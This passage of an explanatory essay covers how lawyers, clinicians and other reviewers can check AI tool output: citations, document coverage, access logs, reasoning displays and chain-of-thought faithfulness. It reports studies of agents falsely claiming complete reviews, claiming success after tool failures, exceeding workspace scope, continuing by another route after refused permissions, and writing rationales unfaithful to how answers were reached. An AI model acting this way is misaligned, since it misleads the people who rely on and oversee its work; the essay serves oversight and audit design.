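3. The passage backs the claim. The reviewer takes each detail separately. The quotation covers the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the start at 12 weeks. That detail may be elsewhere in the section, as the missing evidence often was in this study. If it isn't, the reviewer has to find another source for it or delete it.
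4. Nothing nearby qualifies it. The quotation starts in the middle of a sentence and leaves out who should be counselled. The reviewer reads the whole sentence to see whether it applies to this patient, then the text around it for exceptions, such as people who should not take aspirin.
5. No contrary source is missing. All four guidelines come from American heart and diabetes associations. The tool could not have cited an obstetric guideline with a different dose or starting date, so the reviewer has to look for one elsewhere.

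The quick checks come first because a failure can make the rest unnecessary. If the guideline does not exist, the reviewer does not need to read the text around the quotation. After the fourth step, the reviewer might accept the aspirin and the dose but keep investigating the starting date.

The same order of checks works for a legal claim. Verma describes a real court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 federal decision from New York, for a quotation about a lawyer's duty to supervise. The case exists and the citation is correct, so the filing passes the first step, but it fails the third because the quotation does not appear in the opinion.

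A genuine quotation would still need the other steps. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. For example, a sentence from a dissenting opinion may match the claim perfectly but not be the law.

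The last step is the hardest to support with a display, because a citation can only point to something the tool included. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research tools should show contradictions between sources instead of smoothing them over. Some users already want this. In a study of a citation display, *Attribution Gradients* (2025), two participants using an ordinary document chatbot for comparison asked it for contradictory evidence. A reviewer can do the same, but the chatbot can only find evidence in documents it has access to.

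## Showing what data the AI could reach, opened and missed

A chatbot that finds no contrary evidence may have searched everything or only one folder, and its answer can read the same either way. To tell the difference, a reviewer needs to see what data the tool could reach, what it opened and which few documents it cited.

Suppose the seller of a company has put 1,200 documents in a data room, an online archive that the buyer's lawyers can search. The lawyers ask an AI tool which contracts could cause trouble after the sale. One worry is a change-of-control clause, which typically lets the other party end a contract if the company gets a new owner. The tool writes a memo that cites 22 documents, and a lawyer has to decide whether to sign it.

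### From 1,200 documents to 22

| Set | Documents | Lost at this step | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data room | 1,200 | | |
| Reachable with the tool's permissions | 950 | 250 | The seller restricted a folder, or nobody connected it |
| Returned by the tool's searches | 140 | 810 | The document is irrelevant, uses other words, or fell below the limit on results |
| Opened | 60 | 80 | The model passed over it on the basis of its title or a short extract |
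| Cited | 22 | 38 | The document was no use, or it did not fit the memo |

A line such as "1,200 documents analysed" would hide all of this. The display should show the counts separately because each gap has a different remedy. Somebody has to grant access to the 250 documents, while the 810 may need a search with different words. A lawyer looking for contrary evidence could start with the 38 that the tool opened but did not cite.

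The most important set is everything relevant to the question, and no log records it. Many of the 1,200 documents will be irrelevant, and a relevant side letter may be in somebody's email. *Re:CAP* (2026) calls the gap between what a search returns and what the collection holds the retrieval coverage problem. In its example, an assistant answering a question about a central bank's announcement might use the policy statement and the main news story but miss the new economic projections and the recorded dissents, even though all of them are in the collection.

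Large collections can contain 100 million passages or more and change constantly, so nobody can check every passage for every question. A data room is small enough for all its documents to be listed. Where a full list is impossible, the display should mark the set of relevant documents as "unknown" rather than use the number of reachable documents in its place.

An AI should open every document it cites, but sometimes it doesn't. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes an answer about courage from Alicia, a personal AI agent that the designer Hector Ouilhet Olmos built to answer from his notes. The answer cited his notes on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the music producer Rick Rubin, but Alicia had retrieved neither. It had retrieved one of its own earlier summaries, which credited both, and it didn't mention that summary in the answer. The Damasio note had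 no passage about courage.

A reviewer checked 33 of Alicia's citations and classed 20 as second-hand in this way. This is one person's system, so the rate may be very different elsewhere. Software can easily check for this by comparing the citations with the list of opened files and marking any without a match "cited but not opened".

### Files that fail silently

The tool opened 60 documents but read eight of them only in part. A reviewer could not tell this from the memo, and other failures are just as hard to detect.

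| Failure | Example | How software can detect it | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off file | The tool reads the first 30 pages of a 90-page contract | Compare the pages read with the length of the file | "Read pages 1–30 of 90" |
| Unreadable scan | The file contains pictures of pages and no text | Count the characters on each page | "No readable text" |
| Stale copy | The index holds a version from before an amendment | Compare the dates of the copy and the original | "Copy of 1 December; original changed 3 December" |
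| Failed connection | A login has expired, so a folder returns nothing | Search for a document known to be there | "Folder not searched" |

The last row is particularly easy to get wrong, because a failed search and an empty folder can both appear as "0 results". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates failures that produce an error, such as a timeout, from those that report success but return empty, redacted, corrupted or truncated content. This difference explained almost all the variation in the paper's results on whether models state values their tools never returned.

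According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents treat an empty result as data. It cites a study by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error flag stopped models from inventing values when a data service failed. Search is harder to fix this way because a search that returns the closest passages will return something even when nothing useful exists, so there is no error to flag.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that some models claimed success even after a tool had visibly failed. Unsupported claims were much rarer when the models followed a structured policy for reporting evidence, and most of their responses were still useful. A tool's instructions could include such a policy, but the software, not the model, should still notify the reviewer of failures.

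### Why the counts should come from a log

AI agents often misreport what they have read, so asking the AI for a statement of scope is the easiest way to get one but an unreliable one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could take in all the files for a task at once, so none had to skip any because of length. The study compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had read.

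In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The reports on those runs fell into three groups:

- 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review;
- 27.5% did not mention the gap;
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

The prompts asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review. Every model was misleading in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to share the work with subagents increased the number of files read, but at least 83% of each model's incomplete reviews still did not disclose the gap.

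Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding and warn against applying these rates to all agent work, but the results are still a good reason to take the figures from the log. The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% when they had not.

An AI tool can also open a file but read little of it. The study counted a file as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. A useful log therefore records each file's name and how much of the file the tool read.

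A log can show that certain text entered the model's input at a certain time, but not that the text shaped the answer. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses logs to rank sources by "influence", mostly according to how closely each source matches the answer and the steps before it. The paper cautions that a score of 0.70 does not mean the source contributed 70% of the answer. Running the tool again without a source is a better test of whether that source shaped the answer, though it takes more computing.

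### One contract or every contract

The memo contains two claims that look equally simple. The first is that clause 12 of a supply contract allows termination, which the lawyer can check by reading the clause. Coverage matters a little here, because a later amendment might have changed the clause.

No page can confirm the second claim, that no contract has a change-of-control clause, because contracts don't list the clauses they lack. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in other collections. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any evidence that the question had no answer, because collections mostly record what people know.

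The evidence for a negative claim is how much the search covered. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for when finding nothing justifies the answer "no". A "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete within its scope and that scope includes everything the question covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A full index of the conference's titles justifies a "no" if the phrase doesn't appear in it. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't, because they are incomplete. A full index of the main track doesn't either, because it covers only that track.

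In the data room, S(q) is every contract. The tool has read only 52 documents in full, so the second claim fails and the correct answer is "unknown". The answer would still be "unknown" if the tool had read all 950 documents it could reach, unless somebody had confirmed that the other 250 included no contracts.

Models often break this rule. Min and colleagues tested three fairly small ones. With no special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" from inadequate evidence in 37.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. The models did worst when the evidence was partial but not explicitly described as partial. In the main tests of such cases, no model correctly answered "unknown" more than 27.9% of the time, even with the rule in its instructions. This is worrying because a list of search results is often partial without being labelled as such.

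Stating the rule in the instructions improved overall accuracy. Asking the models to check their own answers had mixed results. After this check, Qwen3.5-9B made far fewer false claims of absence, but it also answered "unknown" in 42.3% of the cases where "no" was justified. Larger models may do better, but software can apply much of the rule without a model by comparing the number of contracts read in full with the number in the room. If any contract was not read in full, the sentence "no contract has a change-of-control clause" should not appear in the memo.

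The lawyers can either narrow the claim or do the work to support it. To support it, they would need to:

1. list every contract in the data room, including any in the restricted folders;
2. get access to the missing ones, or have somebody with access check them;
3. convert the scans into readable text;
4. have the tool read each contract from beginning to end, instead of searching for likely phrases;
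5. confirm from the log that it did so.

The fourth step matters because a contract can include a change-of-control clause without calling it that. It might say that the customer may terminate "if a majority of the shares changes hands", which a search for "change of control" could miss.

An AI tool can read every document and still miss what it was asked to find. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed about one defect in six even when they had read all the evidence. Contract clauses may be easier or harder to find than those defects. The lawyers could estimate how often the tool misses the clause by adding a few contracts known to contain it and counting how many of them the tool reports.

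Checking a random sample of the unread documents takes less work, but it cannot prove that no such clauses exist. If 32 of the 1,148 documents that the tool has not read in full contain one, a random sample of 100 would still miss all 32 about 5% of the time. A sample can show that a clause is uncommon, but in a company sale a single important contract can matter.

### A scope statement

The software could put this beside the claim about change-of-control clauses:

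> **Question:** Does any contract in the data room have a change-of-control clause?
>
> **What the search supports:** None found in the 52 documents read in full. Unknown for the other 1,148.
>
> - **In the data room:** 1,200 documents, as listed on 4 December 2026 at 09:00
> - **Not reachable:** 250, in the "Employment" and "Restricted" folders
> - **Search terms:** "change of control", "change in control", "assignment"
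> - **Returned:** 140
> - **Opened:** 60, of which 8 only in part (show files and pages)
> - **Cited:** 22 (all among the opened files)
> - **Opened from outside this matter:** none

A busy lawyer most needs the second line, because it replaces the memo's claim with one the search can support. The search terms let the lawyer notice if a phrase is missing. The time matters because the seller may add documents the next day.

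Medical researchers who review the published evidence on a treatment already keep records like this. In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du describes searches of three databases that produced 9,643 records, or 5,032 groups of records after the team combined exact duplicates. The team did not start screening the studies because it still had another database to deal with. Du now keeps every query, checks the number of results shown in the database against the number in the exported file, and notes any limits on access. Du also prefers writing "not yet searched" to leaving a cell empty, because a reader could easily take an empty cell to mean that a search found nothing.

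### What a clinical note leaves out

Some of the best figures on omissions come from AI-drafted clinical notes. An ambient scribe is a tool that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note for the clinician to approve. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of such tools and related ones. They report that omissions accounted for most errors:

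| Type of error | How often | Share classed as major |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 16.7% |
| Hallucination | 1.47% of note sentences | 44% |

A major error was one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate is based on the transcript and the hallucination rate on the note, which is usually much shorter, so omissions probably outnumber hallucinations by more than the difference in percentages. A typical omission is less serious, however. In a direct comparison, AI left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented detail.

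When an AI scribe's note says the patient has asthma, the clinician can ask whether that is true. But if the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the note may still read well. O'Kane and colleagues explain that the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the clinician may have only memory to rely on. The check may also come at the end of a day of similar consultations. Another doctor who relies on the note next month won't have that memory, because they weren't at the consultation.

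The lawyer in the data room is in a worse position than the clinician, who at least heard the conversation. The lawyer may never have seen the 1,148 documents that the tool did not read in full.

For a clinical note, the equivalent of the scope statement would show when the recording started and stopped, whether anyone paused it, and which parts the software could not make out. Speech recognition often drops or misreads short replies such as "mm-hm", which may be the patient's only answer to a question about symptoms. The display could also list parts of the transcript missing from the note. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of likely omissions as a possible future feature. Most small talk belongs outside the note, so a full list would be too long to read. It should probably cover only things like drugs, doses, allergies, symptoms and decisions.

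### Access that was too wide

Reviewers can also use the access record to check whether the tool reached data it should not have. If one of the 60 documents it opened belonged to another client of the law firm, the firm would have a serious problem even if every sentence of the memo were correct. A hospital would have a similar problem if a tool drafting a referral letter opened a restricted psychiatric record that it did not need.

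Often the tool has stayed within permissions that were too broad. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. The display therefore has to compare what the tool accessed with the task as well as with its permissions. That is easier if somebody writes down the expected scope first, such as "this client's data room only".

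The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Asked what they would like to have:

- 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs;
- 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources;
- 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity;
- 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed.

One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's folders showing where the agent had gone and what it had looked at. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through social media and professional contacts, so they may care more about permissions than most people. Those who want a record also may not read it, as only 26.2% of respondents said they watched which files the agent read. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent accessed,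 instead of simply showing more.

Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting the agent read-only access. This is reasonable for code, because reading a file doesn't break it. But in law and medicine, reading the wrong file may breach confidentiality, and a system that asks for approval only before making changes wouldn't warn anyone.

Permission settings are not a reliable guide to what a tool could reach. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (July 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Michael and Roesner (2026) set up each commercial agent with a new account, granted it a few permissions where it offered any, gave it tasks, then withdrew the permissions and tried again. The products tended either to ask the user to approve action after action, which encourages people to click without reading, or to let an AI decide with little explanation.

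Several findings matter to a reviewer:

- In the Claude chatbot, the setting "Needs approval" did not always lead to a request for approval. Claude created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times.
- Once a user had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it.
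- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, and it opened Gmail freely.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clear switch for automatic approval, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner tested the products mainly in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. They also could not see inside the software. Even so, the results suggest that a scope statement should record the access the AI had during the task, rather than copy it from the settings page. It should also record whether a person or a program approved each request.

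The record should also include refused requests. One of Salerno's interviewees had turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. A reviewer could check this if the log listed each refusal next to what the agent opened afterwards.

### Who may see the access record

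An access record can expose confidential material. A file name such as "Settlement with former finance director" reveals the settlement even if nobody opens the file. Search terms can contain a patient's name, and a full log may include passwords, private messages and the text of every document the tool read. It also records what employees did and when, so a manager could use it to monitor them.

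Shi and DiFranzo (2026) address this objection in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, which examines 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only nine clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. They propose keeping one underlying record and giving each role a view limited to its purpose. Every view carries the same identifier for the action, so people using different views can confirm they are discussing the same event.

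For the data room, the views might be:

| Role | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer reviewing the memo | The scope statement, with links to documents the lawyer may already open | Names and contents of restricted documents |
| Colleague cleared for the restricted folders | The same, plus the names of the restricted documents | Other clients' files |
| Security staff | File identifiers, times, permissions and refused requests | The text of the documents |
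| Another client whose file the tool opened | What the tool opened, on whose authority, and whom to contact | Everything about the sale |

Anbalagan and colleagues agree that a display of evidence must respect access controls and redaction. A tool may have wider permissions than the reviewer, so a link or quoted passage could otherwise reveal the contents of a file that the reviewer is not allowed to see.

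The drawback of separate views is that the lawyer who sees "250 documents not reachable" can't judge whether they matter. They might be old payslips or include the company's largest contract. The display can reduce this problem by giving the type of document without its name, for example "12 customer contracts", and by naming a colleague with clearance to check them. The colleague can then record whether any of the 12 has a change-of-control clause, without revealing anything else in them.

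## Choosing what reasoning to display

The lawyer in the data room now knows what the tool read. Suppose the tool's memo includes a warning that a customer could end its supply contract after the sale. The lawyer can open the contract, but would also like to see how the tool derived the warning from it.

Software can show a model's reasoning in several ways, none of which is necessarily a true record of how the model reached its answer. A made-up justification can still help a reviewer if it makes the mistake easy to see. Even accurate reasoning can do harm if it reads so well that nobody checks it.

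### Five kinds of display

| Display | What it contains | For the supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Everything the model writes before its answer, including false starts | Pages of text in which the model reads clause 12, miscounts the shares, corrects itself and tries another clause |
| Summary of the trace | A shorter version, usually by another model | "Compared the termination clause with the terms of the sale" |
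| Rationale | An explanation that the model writes for the reader | A paragraph arguing that the sale triggers clause 12 |
| List of actions | Searches, files opened and calculations run, taken from a log | "Opened supply contract, pages 1–14" |
| List of assumptions and doubts | What the answer takes for granted, and what remains open | "Assumes that no later amendment changed clause 12" |

The raw trace is the fullest of these and the hardest to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 raw traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace. Only 1,171 contained anything to check, and the others were remarks such as "This seems reasonable". In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 as the hardest to understand and the most tiring, and found summaries and explanations written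 afterwards easier to follow.

A raw trace can contain clues that a shorter version loses. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study examined a trace about how often a New York Yankees baseball player batted in 1977. The model first gave some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", then repeated them in later steps as fact, without new evidence. It also gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but left him out of the comparison. A summary that gave only the final statistics would have hidden both warning signs.

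A list of actions is as dependable as the log it comes from, but Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, point out that such a list can't show that the conclusion is correct. They also propose an "assumption ledger", which would list each assumption with its source, its author, its status and the conclusions that depend on it. The ledger would separate assumptions the user has accepted from those the software has inferred. A second list would hold open questions until somebody answers or dismisses them. Both ideas suit professional review well, but Conklin and North have not yet reported results from testing their workspace with users.

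### What the leading products show

Chen and colleagues recorded what seven providers showed in March 2026. The table combines their list with later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The entries for Google and xAI cover Gemini 3, Grok 3 and Grok 4, so they may be out of date.

| Provider | In the chat product | Through the interface for developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
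| Anthropic | Summary | On Claude 5 and later, nothing by default and a summary on request |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

Conklin and North report that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company still hid the text of the reasoning trace in September 2026. They found that the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 returned that text to developers.

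If a company builds a review tool on a recent Claude model and keeps Anthropic's default setting, the tool will have no reasoning to show the reviewer. Chen and colleagues list raw reasoning as available to developers for Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic's documentation describes a summary for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's developer page *Extended thinking* adds that a different model writes the summary. That second model can also leave out a mistake or a doubt before the reviewer sees it. Customers who need the full trace of a Claude 4 model have to ask Anthropic's sales team.

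The companies give brief reasons for withholding raw traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older models o3 and o4-mini, says they are withheld "for safety". Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* refers to "preventing misuse". But OpenAI lets people see the raw traces of gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and run. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer this "for the time being".

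Developers probably also have a commercial reason not to display raw traces, since a competitor can train its own model on them. In the study of DeepSeek-R1's traces, training on the raw traces made models more accurate than training on summaries or later explanations. A competitor would therefore most want to copy the raw traces, even though people found them the hardest to read.

An organisation that wants raw traces can choose a model that provides them. For most reviewers, though, a summary or a rationale is more realistic, and it is more useful to decide how to lay it out.

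### The formats people like and the formats that help

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning;
- plain steps, from the instruction to think step by step;
- a majority vote, in which the model solves the problem five times and the screen shows one solution from the majority with the level of agreement;
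- a plan, followed by the steps that carry it out;
- a series of smaller questions, answered in order;
- a general template from earlier problems, filled in for this one.

The researchers used 27 problems, a mix of school arithmetic, factual questions that require several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in all six formats. The researchers then planted one mistake in each of 42 solutions to nine of the problems. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, each looked for errors in one problem shown in all six formats, with mistakes planted in only some of the six solutions.

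| Format | Preferred overall | Picked the faulty step | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

(Lim and colleagues give no separate figure for people who noticed that something was wrong but picked the wrong step.)

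Plain steps did best on both measures. The plan was the most popular format but did badly on both, though its lead of 13 votes to 11 is too small to show that people strongly prefer it. With the smaller questions, people found the faulty step almost as often as with plain steps, but they reported more nonexistent errors than with any other format. In a survey afterwards, more people chose the smaller questions than any other format as the best for locating errors. In professional work, a false alarm wastes time and can lead a reviewer to "correct" something that was right.

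Each format received at most 50 judgements, split between flawed and correct solutions, so a gap of several percentage points may come from one or two people. For the factual questions, the researchers planted mistakes only in the smaller-question and template formats, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is still large enough to take seriously.

Another experiment found that people can like a display without benefiting from it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning rewritten for the reader, again on maths problems. People rated it as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but they were not significantly better at judging or correcting the answers, possibly because the rewritten version was considerably longer. A buyer who chooses a display based on a satisfaction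 survey could easily end up with one that doesn't help reviewers catch more mistakes.

### Tools that help find the faulty step

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make reasoning steps easier to inspect. They gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong unit or a missing step. One group read the solutions as ordinary text, and the other three used interactive versions.

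| Display | Picked the faulty step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 79.3% |
| Interactive lines of simplified code | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.2% |

The interactive text showed one step at a time, gave each quantity its own colour and kept the original problem in view. Those features alone improved results by about 13 percentage points. The graph did a little better, but there was no statistically significant difference between the three interactive versions in how well people told right solutions from wrong ones. An organisation could probably get much of the benefit by separating the steps and keeping the source material beside them, without drawing any graphs.

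The graph group correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 85.6% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary-text group. These scores are hard to interpret because someone who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%. The figures for finding the faulty step don't have this problem. But each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which were the weakness of the smaller-question format in the study by Lim and colleagues.

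Software can also flag suspect steps. Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag that checks factual claims with a web search and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It marks doubtful steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. In a test on the 13 traces, it found an average of 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged actually contained errors. When GPT-5 was asked to judge each sentence instead, it found fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43%).

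The tool raised roughly two false flags for every real one, so reviewers might learn to ignore its red marks. Many of the false flags arose because the tool misjudged one early step and then flagged the steps after it too. A reviewer can clear all of these together by checking the first step. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but there was no comparison group, and the other experiments give reason not to rely on ratings.

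### Missing steps and agreeable verdicts

These problems all had a right answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied moral judgements, where correctness is harder to establish. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture of a social situation, a short description, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a model's reasoning for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

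| Reasoning | Said it had an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about six in ten of the omitted steps. The true rate may be higher, because 15.5% of those who read sound reasoning also said it had an error, so some people credited with catching an omission may have been guessing. On the other hand, some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating.

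Omissions were also the most common fault in the models' unaltered reasoning. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error reported about as much trust (3.12) as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who noticed it reported less (1.99). This does not prove that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does, since someone who spots a contradiction has a good reason to disagree afterwards. Either way, a reviewer's trust is a poor guide to whether they have checked the reasoning.

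Wording also affected how often people reported an error: 50.4% did when the reasoning used hedges such as "might" or "perhaps", compared with 40.5% when the same reasoning used words like "definitely" and "clear". These figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Confident wording made almost no difference to agreement or trust. Phrases such as "it is evident that" are easy to remove from a rationale, and reviewers lose nothing without them.

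A second AI model can search for missing steps, but it may also flag sound reasoning. When asked generally to find errors, the checking model caught 31% of the omissions. When given a description of the possible types of error, it caught 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

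### When the steps can be checked

Reasoning was much more useful in the maths experiments, perhaps because students could recalculate each line of a solution, whereas there was no comparable way to check a step in a moral argument. But the studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared two ways of showing the same reasons within one experiment. They gave 204 people online either logic puzzles in words or puzzles about patterns in pictures. People answered, read a model's reasons for an answer, then decided again. Some saw the reasons as text, and others saw them as a graph that linked premises and objections to a conclusion. The reasons supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles.

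For the word puzzles, people with the graph followed the wrong reasons less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard puzzles. For the picture puzzles, the graph made people 23 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one and 19 points more likely to reject a right answer. Wang and colleagues think the graph suited the word puzzles because each box was a logical step that people could follow. In the picture puzzles, the boxes described shapes in words, which people had to compare with the image. Several people asked for highlighting on the image.

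Here too, people preferred the display that helped them less. They were more satisfied with the graph for pictures, though it worsened their performance, and less satisfied with it for words, though it improved their performance.

Explanations that readers can't easily test seem to work mainly as arguments for accepting the answer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers. The picture puzzles don't show this kind of persuasion, because the graph made people more likely to reject correct answers.

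What the tool displays should depend on what the reviewer can do with each step. An accountant can recalculate a depreciation charge, so the display should show the inputs and every line of the calculation. A lawyer can compare each element of a legal test with the facts. A radiologist needs a mark on the image more than a paragraph about it. But if the AI concludes that a company's management is "strong", an auditor can't verify any of the steps behind that conclusion. The auditor would do better with the underlying evidence, including anything unfavourable, and a list of relevant information the tool lacks.

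Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, not professionals reviewing work in their own field, so the percentages should not be applied to a law firm or a hospital. A tax lawyer who knows the test by heart may notice a missing condition at once, but may also accept an argument without scrutiny because they already agree with its conclusion. Wrong suggestions on mammograms sometimes misled even very experienced radiologists. The advice to make each step checkable is more likely to hold for professionals than any particular percentage, because experts also need something to check a step against.

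### A poor rationale and a better one

Suppose clause 12 of the supply contract lets the customer terminate "if a majority of the shares changes hands". A tool might explain its warning like this:

> After careful review of the whole agreement, the sale clearly gives the customer a right to terminate. The clause is broad and plainly covers this kind of transaction. The buyer should seek the customer's consent.

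A better version would be:

> **Conclusion:** The customer can terminate after the sale.
>
> 1. The customer may terminate "if a majority of the shares changes hands" (supply contract, clause 12).
> 2. The buyer is acquiring 600 of the company's 1,200 shares (sale agreement, clause 2).
> 3. 600 shares are a majority, so the sale meets the condition.
>
> **Assumed:** No later amendment changed clause 12.
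>
> **Not checked:** Whether other shareholders are selling at the same time.

Both versions reach the same wrong conclusion, since 600 is exactly half of 1,200, not a majority. A lawyer can spot the error in the second version within seconds, because the third step gives them something to calculate. The first version has no numbers, and the words "clear" and "plainly" discourage the reader from looking for any. It would also fit almost any contract and any sale, and a rationale that general probably contains nothing to check.

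The last line of the better version matters once the lawyer has found the mistake. If another shareholder sells even one share in the same deal, a majority will change hands after all, and the warning will be right for a different reason.

Numbered steps can still omit a condition. Clause 12 might also require the customer to give notice within 30 days, and the rationale would read just as smoothly without that requirement. The lawyer should therefore open the clause, list its conditions and check that the steps cover each one.

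## What stated reasoning proves about how a conclusion was reached

The lawyer can check each step against clause 12 to see whether the steps support the warning, but not whether the tool used them to reach it. Suppose the partner who set the task had added, "I expect this customer can walk away after the sale." The tool could give the same rationale whether it worked out its answer from the clause or followed the partner's remark and then wrote steps to support it.

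### Three questions about the same text

A reviewer can ask three things about stated reasoning:

1. Is the argument sound?
2. Does it report what actually produced the answer?
3. If there were a problem, would the reasoning reveal it?

Whether a rationale is sound is a separate question from whether it is faithful to how the tool reached its conclusion. The rationale that called 600 of 1,200 shares a majority was unsound, but it may have been faithful, because the tool may have made that mistake in reaching its conclusion. A correct argument is unfaithful if the tool wrote it to justify a conclusion it had taken from the partner. Reviewers can also miss a mistake that the rationale states openly.

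In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example of that last problem. They had three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) look for security flaws in code. Three AI judges then received the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that people had classed as incorrect, the judges marked only four as incorrect.

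One of those analyses claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program set aside too little memory. This can't happen, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. All the judges accepted the claim, although they had everything they needed to reject it. A stricter marking scheme didn't solve the problem, because the judges then marked almost nothing as correct.

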